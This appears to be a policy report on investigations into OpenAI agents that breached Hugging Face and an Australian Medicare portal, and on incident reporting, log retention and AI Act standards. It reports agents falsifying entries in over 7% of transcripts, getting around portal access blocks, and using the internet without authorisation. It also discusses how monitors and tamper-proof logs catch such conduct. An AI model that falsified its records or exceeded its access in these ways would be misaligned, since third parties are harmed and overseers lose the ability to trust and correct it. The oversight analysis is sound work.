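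Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To estimate how much activity was missing, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The agents had also deliberately falsified actions in over 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which would stop an agent from editing old entries but not from causing a false entry to be recorded. To detect false entries, an investigator needs a second record that the agent can't influence, such as a log of network traffic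 from a separate device.

Records from two organisations can confirm each other. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in a storage account elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also seen the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies could then tell they were probably investigating the same incident.

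OpenAI controlled most of what METR saw. It chose the dates the investigation could cover and could redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had sensibly withdrawn its internal model from use and locked away the weights. Because it kept the weights, a later investigation could still run the model under controlled conditions.

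Logs are of little use if nobody reads them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what had happened. Better evidence comes from a live incident in September, when the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

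### Reporting the Australian breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around blocks on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Documents covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, and a legal deadline could shorten the second. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a 2025 EU code of practice interprets as within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A 15-day limit starting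 on 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI's email.

A reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent accessed no personal health records or sensitive data, so a duty to report only serious harm might not have applied. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company now thinks it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information, and that it would support mandatory breach reporting.

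The recipient also needs a reliable process for handling notices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that often received hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, and the agency took five more days to alert the national cyber security centre. Governments could publish a dedicated contact and ask developers to sign their notices digitally, which would make hoaxes easy to reject.

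Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, apparently not including the Australian breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect a victim whose systems are still vulnerable, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim.

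OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, about 11 months before the hearing. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If OpenAI had kept its test records for only six months, it would have no records for nearly half of the period under review.

### Turning "appropriate" into a test

Lawmakers can turn "without undue delay" into a number of days, but many of the AI Act's other requirements are harder to make precise. For example, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves the details to *harmonised standards*, and regulators presume that a company that follows them complies with the requirements they cover.

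In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. At the time, the two bodies aimed to finish the main standards by late 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties, and the EU has since postponed them through the Digital Omnibus.

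An auditor could check "appropriate accuracy" for the pharmacy assistant if a standard specified:

- the measure, such as wrong doses per 1,000 answers
- the limit and the required confidence, such as at most one, with 95% confidence
- the questions, such as a random sample from recent use that the company hasn't seen in advance
- the system, including its current prompt and tools

She could then test about 3,000 answers and pass the assistant if none contained a wrong dose. Choosing the limit is harder. One wrong dose in 1,000 may be tolerable if a pharmacist checks every answer but unacceptable if patients use the assistant directly. A standard that also covers recruitment software can't sensibly set one number for every use. If it lets each company choose its own limit, the auditor can check that the company met that limit but still has to judge whether it was appropriate.

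Standards bodies often avoid this problem by regulating the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can certify that a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records, but the certificate doesn't mean any particular model is safe.

OpenAI later called for international standards that include shared definitions of high-quality evidence and a minimum level of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Their engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, but the companies would be helping to set limits for their own models.
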